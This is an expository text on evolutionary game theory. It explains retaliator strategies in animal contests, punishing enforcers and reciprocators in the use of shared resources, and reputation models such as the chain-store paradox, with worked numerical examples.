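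There were five strategies. Mice, which correspond to the doves above, never used their weapons and fled from anyone who did. Hawks always used theirs. Bullies attacked opponents that fought harmlessly but backed down from those that hit back. Retaliators answered an attack with an attack. Prober-retaliators did too, but 5% of the time they also attacked unprovoked, and they kept attacking if the opponent didn't respond in kind. Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing, with these average scores for the strategy on the left:

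| | Retaliator | Prober-retaliator | Bully | Hawk | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliator | 29.0 | 23.1 | 57.1 | −22.3 | 29.0 |
| Prober-retaliator | 26.9 | 21.9 | 59.4 | −20.1 | 56.7 |
| Bully | 11.9 | 11.2 | 41.5 | 4.9 | 80.0 |
| Hawk | −18.1 | −18.9 | 74.6 | −19.5 | 80.0 |
| Mouse | 29.0 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 29.0 |

Against retaliators, no strategy scores higher than the 29.0 that retaliators score against each other. Maynard Smith and Price therefore called retaliation an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), while noting that mice do equally well. But retaliation doesn't meet their own definition of an ESS, which requires retaliators to break this tie by scoring higher against mice than mice do, because both score 29.0 there too.

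Maynard Smith and Price expected real populations to consist mainly of retaliators and prober-retaliators. Probing is an advantage only against mice, and it becomes the better strategy when mice exceed 7% of the population. They pointed out that some animals would always behave like mice because they are young, old, sick or injured.

Probing also counteracts the drift toward mice. By these scores, prober-retaliators can invade a mixture of mice and retaliators once mice exceed 7%, whereas bullies can invade only above 25% and hawks only above 48%. Mice then become rarer because they do badly against prober-retaliators. As they do, retaliators again outperform prober-retaliators, because they score higher against both types. The three-strategy game has no probers to keep doves rare.

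Retaliation also requires the victim to survive the first blow. Maynard Smith and Price noted that hawks would be an ESS if each dangerous act caused a serious injury 90% of the time. The same would be true if retreating unharmed were as bad as a serious injury, as it might be for an animal that fights only once in its life for a mate.

### A second stable outcome

The 1973 analysis considered only populations in which nearly every animal used the same strategy. In a 1975 correction, J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves simulated many generations of selection and found that the population settled into a stable mixture of hawks and bullies.

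The scores in the table are consistent with this. When 58% of animals are hawks and 42% are bullies, both average about 20.4. A rare mouse would get 19.5, a prober-retaliator 13.6 and a retaliator only 11.4, because so many of its opponents are hawks. Retaliation may therefore never spread in a population that starts with many hawks and bullies. Hawks and bullies outscore mice only narrowly, though, and chance variation in the simulated contests could account for the difference.

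The mathematician Christopher Zeeman applied the replicator dynamics to a version with four strategies. He reported in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* that retaliation was the best strategy but only a "weak attractor", because the game was unstable, meaning that tiny changes in the payoffs could alter the whole pattern of evolution. In a stabilized version, retaliation became a proper attractor, so a population returns to it after any small disturbance. But a mixture of hawks and bullies also became an attractor, which Zeeman thought might help explain how pecking orders evolve.

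A simplified payoff table in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies* (Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues, 1981) suggests why the second outcome is easy to miss. Retaliators there do exactly as well as hawks against both hawks and bullies, so a few can survive in a hawk-bully mixture and gain an advantage when they meet each other. If retaliators do even slightly worse than hawks, as in the 1973 scores, they die out before they can benefit from meeting.

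Schuster and colleagues also show that when all five strategies are present, mice can accumulate by drift among retaliators until hawks, bullies or prober-retaliators invade, after which the population may cycle back to retaliation. But if the prize is worth less than the time wasted in a long display, bullies do well among retaliators because they give up quickly. With the paper's numbers for this case, the population settles at one-third bullies and two-thirds retaliators, and mice can no longer drift in.

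### Small differences between retaliators and doves

A slight advantage over doves is enough to make retaliation an ESS. Suppose retaliators occasionally test their opponents, so that when a retaliator meets a dove, the retaliator's average payoff is 1.1 and the dove's is 0.9. A rare dove in a population of retaliators then gets 0.9 while the retaliators get 1 from each other, so selection removes the dove. Retaliators do better than doves as long as hawks make up less than about 9% of the population.

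But this advantage doesn't help retaliation get started. In a population of half hawks and half doves, a rare retaliator would now average 0.05, still far below the 0.5 that hawks and doves get.

If being ready to fight instead lowered a retaliator's fitness slightly, say by 0.01 per contest, perhaps because it needed heavier horns, doves would steadily replace retaliators until hawks could invade. Whether retaliation lasts therefore depends on differences so small that they would be hard to measure in wild animals.

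*Evolutionary games under incompetence* (2017) models animals that can make mistakes in carrying out their strategies, with competence ranging from 0 to 1. Hawks are an ESS when competence is below one-third. Between one-third and 1 the game is stable, and the instability returns only when competence is perfect.

### What recognition would add

Retaliators respond to an opponent's attack during the fight, so nobody needs to know their disposition beforehand. But this means they don't deter hawks in the ordinary sense. Hawks attack doves and retaliators alike, and retaliation makes attacks rarer only because it causes hawks to leave fewer offspring. Doves benefit from this as much as retaliators do, but don't suffer the losses from fighting.

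Retaliators can have an advantage over doves if attackers recognize them. Suppose attackers recognize a retaliator with probability *p*, and display instead of attacking when they do. Retaliators get 1 from these encounters and −1 from the rest, an average of 2*p* − 1, while doves get 0 from attackers. Retaliators do better than doves if attackers recognize them more than half the time. The presence of attackers then makes retaliation more common, whereas unrecognized retaliators become less common relative to doves.

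Memory has the same effect. If an attacker fights a retaliator once and only displays in later encounters, the retaliator loses 1 the first time and gains 1 each time after that. It breaks even with a dove after two encounters and is ahead after three.

Maynard Smith and Price also considered whether an animal could benefit from being recognized as a reckless fighter, since the best response to a hawk is to flee. Mimics might fake rage, as they might in the trust game, so the sign of recklessness would have to be impossible to copy. They suggested musth in male elephants as an example. During musth, a dark fluid runs down the elephant's face from glands near the temples, and other elephants avoid the animal. An elephant in this state is more like a recognizable hawk than a retaliator, because it is dangerous even to those that leave it alone.

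Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, argued that revealing one's intentions brings no advantage in contests settled purely by display, where the animal that continues longer wins. If animals could make false announcements, they would all claim that they would go on forever. Even a truthful announcement of great persistence doesn't help against opponents that ignore it, and two animals committed to very long displays both lose heavily when they meet. An animal that announces a short display lets its opponent outlast it. He cites a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish by Simpson, who found no consistent difference between eventual winners and losers until near the end of a contest.

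Recognizable retaliators could still have an advantage, because this argument depends on opponents ignoring a truthful warning that an animal will persist for a long time. The attackers in the calculation above do change their behavior when they recognize danger.

### Restraint and retaliation in real animals

Many animals hold back in fights. Maynard Smith and Price mention male snakes that wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer that push antlers together but don't strike when an opponent turns and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backward that two males have to kneel to fight. According to *Evolution and Theory of Games*, the London Review of Books' review of Maynard Smith's later book, restrained fighting certainly exists in some species, but biologists still disagreed about how common it was.

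These examples fit the model but don't directly test it, because populations of retaliators and doves would both fight with restraint. A better test would be whether animals that break the restraint provoke dangerous counterattacks, and whether the counterattacks lower their reproductive success. Maynard Smith credits the zoologist Valerius Geist with stressing the importance of retaliation in animal conflict in 1966, before game theorists took it up.

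There is clearer evidence that animals assess each other's strength before a serious fight. When funnel-web spiders compete for a web, they shake it, which reveals how heavy each one is, and the lighter spider retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to a spider's back can turn a likely loser into a winner. But a heavy spider won't necessarily fight back, so the ability to assess strength would protect retaliators only if stronger animals were also more ready to retaliate.

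## Enforcers and reciprocators in the use of shared resources

Doves can undermine a population of retaliators because they benefit from retaliation without fighting. People who share a fishery, forest or pasture can face the same problem. If some of them punish overuse at a loss to themselves, those who use the resource sparingly but punish nobody do better than the punishers. The economists Sethi and Somanathan (1996) showed in *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use* that the punishers can still survive.

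### Three kinds of users

In the model, *n* people harvest the same resource. An hour's work brings in a harvest worth *A*, which falls as total work rises, and the same hour could have earned *w* elsewhere. Someone who works *x* hours therefore gains *x*(*A* − *w*) compared with working elsewhere. Self-interested people overharvest because each extra hour lowers everyone's return, while the person working it bears only a small part of that loss.

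Sethi and Somanathan reduce the choice to a low effort, *x*ₗ, and a high one, *x*ₕ. Defectors choose the high effort. Cooperators choose the low one and leave defectors alone. Enforcers also choose the low effort, but each of them punishes every defector once, which takes δ from the defector and costs the enforcer γ. If *D* and *E* are the shares of defectors and enforcers in the population, the payoffs are:

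| Type | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperator | *x*ₗ(*A* − *w*) |
| Defector | *x*ₕ(*A* − *w*) − δ*nE* |
| Enforcer | *x*ₗ(*A* − *w*) − γ*nD* |

Enforcers never do better than cooperators, because they harvest the same amount and punishing lowers their payoff. The two do equally well only when there are no defectors. But cooperators depend on enforcers, because if nobody punishes, defectors do better than cooperators in any population that mixes freely, according to *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of the field.

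People in this model gradually copy whoever is doing well, following the replicator dynamics, rather than working out whether punishing is worthwhile. Sethi and Somanathan assume that no one punishes cooperators for failing to punish, because field studies show little evidence of it. In Friedman and Singh's model, by contrast, group members lose status if they don't take revenge.

### How enforcers outlast defectors

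Suppose that overharvesting adds 3 to a person's payoff, and that a defector would lose 5 to punishment if everyone else were an enforcer. (In the full model the gain shrinks as more people overharvest, but a fixed gain is easier to follow.) If enforcers are a share *E* of the population, defectors lose 5*E*, so they do worse than cooperators when 5*E* is greater than 3, or when enforcers exceed 60% of the population.

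Now suppose that 10% of people are defectors, 20% are cooperators and 70% are enforcers, and that an enforcer would lose 1 by punishing an entire population of defectors. With so few defectors, an enforcer gets only 0.1 less than a cooperator, while a defector gets 0.5 less. The share of defectors falls to 6.5% after one unit of time and 3.8% after two, so enforcers lose less by punishing as time goes on. By the time the defectors have gone, about 74% of people are enforcers and 26% are cooperators. Cooperators have increased faster than enforcers, but the defectors disappeared before enforcers could become too rare to stop them.

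Sethi and Somanathan proved that a population can settle in two ways. One is for everyone to defect, which is stable whatever the numbers, since a few enforcers among many defectors do little damage and pay heavily for it. The other is a mix of cooperators and enforcers, which can be stable only if

δ*n* > (*x*ₕ − *x*ₗ)(*A* − *w*),

with *A* taken at its value when everyone restrains themselves. In words, a defector whom everybody punished would have to lose more than overharvesting brings. The enforcers' share must also exceed the right-hand side divided by the left, which is 3/5 in the example. Any mix above that level will do. Defectors and enforcers can also balance each other with no cooperators present, but the smallest disturbance ends that balance.

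The payoff enforcers lose by punishing, γ, does not appear in the condition, but it affects how large an influx of defectors the norm can withstand. If the example starts with 62% enforcers, 28% cooperators and 10% defectors, defectors are at a slight disadvantage at first. But punishing them reduces the enforcers' share to below 60% before the defectors are gone, and everyone ends up defecting. If γ were a tenth as large, restraint would survive the same influx.

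The SES Library, an online collection of models at Arizona State University, has a runnable version with eight users and a resource that regrows. When each punishment takes 0.5 from a defector, everyone eventually defects and the resource declines sharply. When each punishment takes 7, cooperators and enforcers replace the defectors, and the resource ends only slightly below its starting level.

### Why the norm can collapse and stay collapsed

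The community in the example settled at 74% enforcers. Suppose a new road lets people sell their harvest at a higher price, which raises the gain from overharvesting from 3 to 4. Preventing overharvesting now takes 80% enforcers. The next defector gets 0.3 more than a cooperator, and others start to copy the defector. If the gain rises above 5, no number of enforcers is enough to prevent overharvesting.

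Better equipment has the same effect as a higher price, because it also makes each extra hour more profitable. Anything that weakens punishment has this effect too. Where shunning is the main penalty, for example, punishment weakens once people can find friends and trading partners outside the village. Higher wages elsewhere would protect the norm, but Sethi and Somanathan observe that wages have often lagged behind the other changes when a community opens up to the wider economy. Outsiders whom local people can't punish also threaten the norm, as in the Himalayan region of Kumaun, where villagers rapidly cleared the oak forests after the colonial government opened them to all residents in 1925.

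Suppose the price later falls back and overharvesting again brings only 3. If 5% of people are still enforcers, a defector loses 0.25 to punishment and is still 2.75 ahead of a cooperator. A temporary price rise can therefore end restraint permanently. Sethi and Somanathan count this in favor of their approach. In game theory, self-interested people who deal with each other indefinitely can alternate between cooperation and overuse in almost any pattern, but in the field, cooperation tends to last once established and is very hard to restore once lost.

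The second half of the paper allows the stock of fish or trees to change. A population of cooperators and enforcers keeps a larger stock than a population of defectors does. If prices rise gradually, the stock doesn't change until the norm breaks down, when a tiny further price rise can make the stock fall steeply. The resource survives at a lower level if people stop harvesting while the stock can still replenish itself, but it may disappear if harvesting remains worthwhile when the stock is too small to recover.

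Some newer models also let the temptation to overuse the resource change with the stock. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026), heavy use becomes more attractive as the resource recovers. The resource can hold steady, collapse, or swing between abundance and scarcity forever, depending on the incentives people face when it is nearly exhausted.

### Whether drift wears the enforcers away

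Once the defectors have gone, cooperators and enforcers do equally well, so their shares can drift. In the example, enforcers could fall below 60% with no visible effect until the next defectors arrived. It is worse if a few defectors keep arriving, because enforcers lose a little each time they punish them.

Sethi and Somanathan concede that the norm cannot last if all the newcomers are defectors, but it may last if the newcomers include cooperators, enforcers and defectors. In a numerical example with ten users, newcomers split equally among the three types constantly replace a small part of the population. The population settles at about 56% cooperators and 44% enforcers, with defectors at 1% or less. Because cooperators are the most common type, replacement removes more cooperators than enforcers but adds equal numbers of both, which offsets what enforcers lose by punishing.

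That answer works best where restraint needs few enforcers, and with Sethi and Somanathan's numbers it needs only about 20%. If enforcers and cooperators arrive in equal numbers, they can hold the share of enforcers steady only while cooperators outnumber enforcers, so this kind of drift could never sustain a norm that needs 60% enforcers. Such a norm would need at least three enforcers to arrive for every two cooperators. This might happen if parents and elders teach children to punish, but then teaching sustains the norm as much as selection does.

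### Reciprocators who treat people according to type

While enforcers respond to what people do, the *reciprocators* in Sethi and Somanathan's later paper, *Preference Evolution and Reciprocity* (1999, published in a journal in 2001), respond to what others are like. Reciprocators put a negative weight on the material payoff of materialists and a positive weight on that of people who are altruistic enough. They can invade a population of materialists in a class of games where each person's payoff depends on their own action and on the total of everyone's actions, as when people fish the same lake.

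As an illustration, suppose that in Alger's two-person lake example, reciprocators put a weight of −0.2 on a materialist's fitness and +0.2 on another reciprocator's, and that everyone can see everyone else's type.

| Who is fishing | Effort | Fitness | Total fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two materialists | 4.00 each | 16.00 each | 32.00 |
| Reciprocator and materialist | 4.21 and 3.95 | 16.07 and 15.58 | 31.65 |
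| Two reciprocators | 3.85 each | 16.27 each | 32.54 |

A rare reciprocator nearly always meets materialists and gains from its ill will, as visibly spiteful people do. It ends up with 16.07, compared with 16 for the materialists around it. When reciprocators become common, they mostly meet each other, hold back, and get 16.27.

Reciprocators therefore lower the population's average fitness when they are rare and raise it when they are common. Each meeting between a reciprocator and a materialist wastes fish, and at first reciprocators meet only materialists. Average fitness stays below the materialists' 16 until reciprocators make up about 56% of the population, and rises above it after that. Sethi and Somanathan found that, in general, reciprocal preferences affect efficiency in the same way.

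They infer that reciprocity depends less on how selection works than other social preferences do. People who put a weight of −0.2 on everybody's fitness could also invade the lake, but a group of them would do worse than a group of materialists, so competition between groups would count against them. People who put a weight of +0.2 on everybody's fitness would do well among their own kind but get only 15.85 beside a materialist, so they could not invade one by one. Reciprocators avoid both problems because they are spiteful towards materialists and generous towards one another.

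Reciprocators can also drift, as enforcers can. If reciprocators count unconditional altruists, who have a weight of +0.2, as altruistic enough to deserve goodwill, the two types behave identically when no materialists are around. If altruists drifted above roughly 81% of the population, materialists could invade by exploiting them. A small inflow of materialists helps prevent this drift, because a reciprocator gets 16.07 beside a materialist and an altruist gets 15.85, so selection favors reciprocators. A small inflow of defectors, by contrast, gradually reduces the share of enforcers. This is because materialists fish less when they see that they face a reciprocator, whereas defectors in the 1996 model harvest just as much when they face an enforcer.

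### Seeing acts and seeing types

The two models require people to know different things. Enforcers have to see how much each person took, but only afterward, and nobody needs to know in advance who the enforcers are. Reciprocators have to know whom they are dealing with before they decide how much to take. Materialists have to know this too, or they won't take less when they face reciprocators.

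Acts are usually easier to see than motives, particularly acts like felling a tree or bringing in a boatload of fish. Sethi and Somanathan report that the 1996 results also hold when enforcers fail to catch some defectors, provided they are likely enough to catch them.

Real overusers may anticipate punishment. In *Norm Compliance and Strong Reciprocity*, Sethi and Somanathan consider opportunists who obey a norm only if they expect punishment for disobeying to be likely and severe enough. Opportunists always do better than the punishers in their own group, since they avoid being punished and give up nothing to punish others. But the punishers' presence can make opportunists obey the norm, which benefits the whole group. Hidden punishers benefit in a similar way in Herold's model.

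In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2000) used the indirect evolutionary approach to explain why people manage shared resources better than we would expect if they were purely self-interested. She assumed that materialists live alongside "conditional cooperators", who cooperate if enough others do, and "willing punishers", who will accept a loss to punish free riders. She relied on Güth and Kliemt's results for a game of trust, in which trustworthy people, like avengers, prevail when types are visible and decline when they are hidden. If people get a signal of type that is more accurate than guessing, trustworthy people can remain a substantial part of the population.

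Ostrom's list of such signals includes face-to-face meetings and the ways people have devised to monitor each other. Counting monitoring as a signal makes the two models more alike, because someone who watches what a neighbor takes from the forest each year also learns something about the neighbor's type.

She also cites experiments in which preferences seem to respond to experience, as the approach assumes. In one, 40% of 136 subjects ranked mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma above defecting on a cooperator, although defecting paid them more. In another, 72 subjects first played twelve rounds with changing partners, many of whom let them down, and only 19% then gave that ranking. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different subjects and so did not measure a change in anyone's preferences.

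Reciprocators can also be too tempted to learn others' types. *Preferences and Cooperation* (Harris, 2018) models reciprocators who play a prisoner's dilemma and can spend resources to learn their opponent's type. If cooperation raises fitness only modestly, or if reciprocators value it intensely, they cannot spread from a small share of the population, however few resources the information requires.

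Reciprocators stay rare because they look for each other even when doing so lowers their fitness. Suppose mutual cooperation adds 2 to a reciprocator's fitness but feels worth 5, and finding out a stranger's type subtracts 0.1. Checking feels worthwhile once reciprocators make up 2% of the population, since 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, but it raises their fitness only once they exceed 5%. Between those shares, checking lowers their fitness, so they get stuck near 2%. They can get that far because Harris's players sometimes learn types without any loss of fitness. Reducing the loss to 0.01 makes matters worse, because they then start checking at 0.2%.

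### Neighbors and norms

In the 1996 model every enforcer punishes every defector, which seems unrealistic when people are spread along a long coastline. In *Spatial Evolution of Social Norms in a Common-Pool Resource Game*, Noailly, Withagen and van den Bergh (2005) arranged the same three types around a circle. People see only their two nearest neighbors and copy whichever strategy in their neighborhood has the highest average payoff. All three types can then coexist, which is impossible in a stable state of the original model. In *Local and global interactions in an evolutionary resource game*, Noailly, van den Bergh and Withagen (2009) later used a grid and found that clusters of cooperators and enforcers can survive among large groups of defectors.

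An example with made-up numbers suggests why. Suppose overharvesting adds 3 to a person's payoff, each enforcer takes 4 from a neighboring defector, and punishing a defector lowers the enforcer's payoff by 0.5. A block of several enforcers has defectors on either side. Compared with a restrained person whose neighbors are also restrained, the defector at the edge of the block is 1 worse off and the enforcer next to that defector is 0.5 worse off. That enforcer has no reason to switch, because the only defector in view is a punished one. The defector has no reason to switch either, because the defector on the far side is doing very well. The block therefore persists, even though enforcers may be a tiny minority of the whole population, but it doesn't spread.

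The condition of the resource can also vary from place to place. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) adds this variation to a prisoner's dilemma in which behavior affects the environment, and finds that the variation significantly influences how the population evolves.

Other models replace costly punishment with guilt and disapproval. In *Norms as a Solution to the Tragedy of the Commons* (Mankat, 2024), people who have internalized a norm of restraint feel guilty if they break it. Everyone who overuses the resource faces disapproval, which is stronger when more people hold and follow the norm. Norms spread by imitation and through institutions such as schools. People imitate the socially successful, and success depends on both approval and material payoff. This gives norm-followers an advantage that enforcers never had over cooperators.

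Mankat finds that a society can settle with everyone following the norm, or with some people holding it and the rest overusing the resource. It can also cycle between restraint and overuse even though everyone holds the norm. Suppose avoiding guilt is worth 1, and avoiding disapproval is worth 2 if everyone else shows restraint but nothing if nobody does. As the resource grows, restraint means giving up more. People show restraint until the sacrifice reaches 3, and then they all start overusing the resource at once. Nobody then faces disapproval, so guilt is the only remaining reason for restraint, and overuse continues until the resource has shrunk so far that restraint means giving up less than 1.

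## Reputations for toughness built on a few vindictive types

A person's *reputation* is what others infer about their type from past acts, such as how much they took from a shared forest. In economists' models of reputation, nobody can see anyone else's preferences, but everybody knows what happened in earlier encounters. Even a self-interested person can then gain by taking revenge, because later opponents may conclude that this person enjoys it. They will conclude this only if they think some people really do enjoy revenge.

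### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store with branches in, say, 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one opens, the chain can either give way and share the market, or start a price war that leaves both worse off. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, describe the payoffs with two numbers. The chain gets *a* if the rival stays out, and the rival gets *b* if it opens and the chain gives way. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, the payoffs in each town are:

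| What happens | Rival's payoff | Chain's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival opens, chain gives way | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rival opens, chain fights | −0.5 | −1 |

Selten showed that if everyone is rational and knows the payoffs, the chain gains nothing by fighting the first few rivals to frighten off the rest, although this seems the obvious strategy. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain gives way, and the rival opens a shop because it expects this. In the town before that, a fight can't change what will happen in the last town, so the chain gives way there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All 20 rivals open shops and the chain gets nothing, although it would have had 40 if they had all stayed out.

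Paradoxically, this reasoning holds no matter what has already happened. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, considers a chain that has fought the first 100 of 1,000 rivals. By Selten's logic, the 101st should still open a shop. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, remark of such a rival that repeated fights "cannot and do not shake its absolute confidence" that the chain will now give way. The same logic would apply to a farmer who burned down thieves' barns to deter future thieves, if everyone knew how many thieves were still to come and that the farmer didn't enjoy revenge.

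### A small chance that the chain likes to fight

Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption. In their model, the chain's rivals think there is a small probability *p* that it is tough, meaning that it would rather fight than give way, but only the chain knows whether it is. A tough chain always fights, perhaps because it has unusually low operating costs or because its owner enjoys a fight. An ordinary chain has the payoffs in the table.

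Each rival revises *p* after seeing what happened in the earlier towns. If a rival stayed out, *p* stays the same. If the chain gave way, *p* falls to zero and stays there, because a tough chain would have fought. If the chain fought, *p* rises, unless an ordinary chain would certainly have fought too.

In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson found, a rival with *n* towns left, including its own, stays out if

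*p* > *bⁿ*.

We can see where the powers of *b* come from by starting with the last town. If *r* is the probability of a fight, a rival that opens a shop gets *b* − *r* on average, so it stays out if *r* is greater than *b*. Only a tough chain fights in the last town, so *r* = *p* there.

One town earlier, an ordinary chain may also fight to make the last rival hesitate. If *p* is below *b*, it fights just often enough that a fight would raise the last rival's suspicion to exactly *b*. By Bayes' rule, the suspicion after a fight is *p*/*r*, where *r* is the overall probability of a fight, so *r* = *p*/*b*. This exceeds *b* when *p* exceeds *b*². Each extra town multiplies this threshold for *p* by another *b*.

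With *b* = 0.5 and a 1% chance of toughness, rivals stay out while seven or more towns remain, because 0.5⁷ (about 0.8%) is below 1% and 0.5⁶ (about 1.6%) is above it.

| Towns left | Chance of a fight if the rival opens | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 100% | Stays out |
| 7 | 64% | Stays out |
| 6 | 32% | Opens a shop |

If the chain gives way to the rival in the sixth-from-last town, everyone knows it is ordinary and all the remaining rivals open shops. If it fights, the rivals' suspicion that it is tough rises from 1% to about 3%, and the next rival expects to do equally well by opening a shop or staying out. In equilibrium that rival stays out half the time. This is just enough to make an ordinary chain willing to fight, because it loses 1 by fighting and gains an average of 0.5 × 2 = 1 from the 50% chance of being left alone in the next town. If the next rival opens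 a shop anyway and the chain fights again, the suspicion doubles to about 6%. Even if an ordinary chain keeps fighting until the last town, it gives way there.

With 20 towns, rivals stay out of the first 14 and an ordinary chain gets 28 in total. It would get nothing if rivals were certain that it was ordinary. The number of unprotected towns grows slowly as toughness becomes rarer. Rivals stay out while at least 10 towns remain if the chance of toughness is one in a thousand, and while at least 20 remain if it is one in a million. Markets that are more tempting to enter are harder to protect. With *b* = 0.9, a 1% chance of toughness keeps rivals out only while at least 44 towns remain.

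The chain also has to care about the future. An ordinary chain that values each town less than a third as much as the one before does not fight the first rival that opens a shop.

Milgrom and Roberts reached similar results by assuming a different kind of doubt. In their model, rivals suspect that the chain might follow a fixed rule, such as always fighting. As this doubt shrinks toward zero, the threat still keeps some rivals out, but fights become vanishingly rare. A reputation for revenge could therefore protect someone for years even if others rarely saw them take revenge.

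Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the point that a rival may stay out even if every rival knows that the chain is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. The chain might then fight an entrant to look tough to the others.

### When both sides have a reputation to protect

When a chain faces a different rival in each town, only the chain has a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single rival that meets the same chain repeatedly, where the chain suspects that the rival might be tough enough to keep competing whatever happens. Neither then wants to back down first, because that would reveal it as ordinary.

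Suppose each side has a 1% chance of being tough, with the payoffs above. By Kreps and Wilson's formulas for a continuous-time version, the rival backs down at once in nine cases out of ten. The chain has this advantage because being left alone is worth twice what it loses by fighting, while the rival gains only as much from a shared market as it loses in a fight. Otherwise the two fight until one gives up, and about 35% of these fights last more than half the available time. Nearly all the fighters are ordinary and would have been better off sharing the market from the start. A quarrel between two families afraid of looking weak could drag on in the same way.

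### How much a patient player can count on

Kreps and Wilson worried that their result depended on which doubt they had added. They suspected that a clever choice of doubts could produce almost any outcome, and wrote that game theory was no help in choosing. In Wolitzky's example, adding a small chance that the chain always gives way would change nothing.

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, partly answered this worry. They considered a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows everything that happened before. If there is any chance, however small, that this player always takes the action it would most like to commit to, then in every equilibrium a patient enough player gets almost as much as if it were committed to that action. This remains true if opponents also think the player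 might be some other unusual type.

The proof counts how often opponents can be surprised, and it also works for the trust game. Suppose that 1% of first movers always trust their partner and always take revenge with *v* = 2, and that partners know each first mover's record. As before, a partner betrays only if the chance of revenge is a quarter or less. By Bayes' rule, each time a first mover avenges a betrayal, partners' estimate of the probability that this first mover is vengeful at least quadruples. Three betrayals raise it from 1% to at least 4%, 16% and then 64%. A fourth would raise it above 100%, so partners betray a vengeful first mover at most three times.

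A materialist who imitates the avengers will therefore be betrayed at most three times. Over 100 encounters, the imitator loses 3 in each betrayal and gets 1 in each remaining encounter, for a total of at least 88, while a materialist who always opts out gets 0. With a public record, it is enough for 1% of first movers to be vengeful, compared with a quarter when people met only once.

Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives the guarantee as a formula. If the player values each encounter *d* times as much as the one before, and opponents can be surprised at most *k* times, its average payoff is at least

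*dᵏ* × (payoff when opponents expect the action) + (1 − *dᵏ*) × (worst payoff from taking it).

In the trust game, *k* is 3 and the two payoffs are 1 and −3. The guarantee is about 0.88 when *d* = 0.99, but about −0.08 when *d* = 0.9. The latter is slightly worse than opting out, so the guarantee doesn't help someone who discounts the future that heavily.

Levine and Fudenberg's theorem assumes that both players act at the same time. They note that it needs modifying for other games, where opponents may be unable to tell some strategies apart. For example, a partner who cooperates never learns whether the first mover would have taken revenge. This does no harm here, because the first mover already has the cooperation it wanted.

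### Why reputations wear out

The guarantee covers a player's whole career, viewed from its start. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that if others see a player's acts imperfectly, the player cannot forever keep a false reputation for an action that goes against its interest in a single encounter. Others eventually become certain that the player is ordinary.

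Noise causes this by making each lapse look harmless. When acts are perfectly visible, one failure to take revenge can permanently expose an impostor, so impostors have a strong reason never to fail. Suppose that reports of whether someone took revenge are wrong 10% of the time, and that a first mover's record has made observers 99% sure they are facing an avenger. One report of missed revenge lowers this only to about 98%, even if observers know that materialists secretly skip revenge one time in ten. A materialist therefore gains by skipping revenge once and loses almost no reputation. But skipping it one time in ten raises the share of reports that show missed revenge from 10% to 18%, and after about 160 provocations the record would typically leave observers only about 50% sure.

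Cripps and colleagues consider their result consistent with the earlier guarantee, because a very patient player may keep a good reputation for so long that eventually losing it hardly affects the player's average payoff.

Their theorem also requires that others keep receiving evidence of how the player behaves, no matter what those others do. A threat that always deters people provides no such evidence, because nobody provokes the person who made it. Accidental betrayals would provide it, so materialists' reputations for revenge should eventually fade in the version of the trust game with mistakes.

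Reputations can last if opponents keep becoming uncertain again about a player's type. Wolitzky describes a model in which a player's type is occasionally redrawn at random, as when a son takes over from his father. Even a small chance of this restores the reputation effect. In another model, opponents remember only recent events, and players endlessly build up trust and then exploit it.

Short records can also stop a reputation from forming. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020) models buyers who can see what all earlier buyers did but only a limited number of the seller's past acts. In some equilibria, buyers learn so slowly that even a very patient seller gains nothing from building a reputation. A stranger who has heard only about an avenger's last few quarrels might learn just as slowly.

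### Imitators who sustain deterrence

Mimics who only look angry undermine deterrence, but in the chain-store game ordinary chains imitate tough ones by actually fighting, and this creates nearly all the deterrence. Rivals stay out of the early towns because ordinary chains would fight there too. If only tough chains fought, a rival would face a 1% chance of a fight and would open a shop.

Visible vengefulness benefits the avenger, but a reputation for toughness benefits imitators too. Imitators even do slightly better than avengers, because they stop fighting once a reputation is no longer useful. Suppose that a tough chain enjoys fighting but gains no fitness from the enjoyment. In the 20-town example, an ordinary chain then has a fitness of 28. A tough one has about 27.3, because it also fights the last rival if that rival opens a shop, which happens about two-thirds of the time.

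### Whether selection keeps any vindictive types

That small difference is enough for selection to remove vindictive types. If these payoffs determined reproduction under the replicator dynamics, the share of tough players would halve roughly once per unit of time. One more rival would enter after each halving, so deterrence would shrink steadily and disappear after about 14 units.

A small, steady supply of new vindictive types could prevent this. If mutation made one in a million ordinary players vindictive in each unit of time, the vindictive share would settle at about 1.5 in a million. A player with 100 encounters ahead would still keep out the first 81 challengers.

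But a village of 500 people would usually contain no such person. Villagers might go on believing in vindictive neighbors for a while, since a successful threat is seldom tested. If everyone was ordinary, every challenger known to be the last would succeed, and people who saw this often enough would notice. Once they were certain that nobody was vindictive and that everyone else knew it, Selten's argument would apply again. A single vindictive person who then appeared would gain nothing from fighting, because people who put the probability of vindictiveness at exactly zero would not raise it, whatever they saw.

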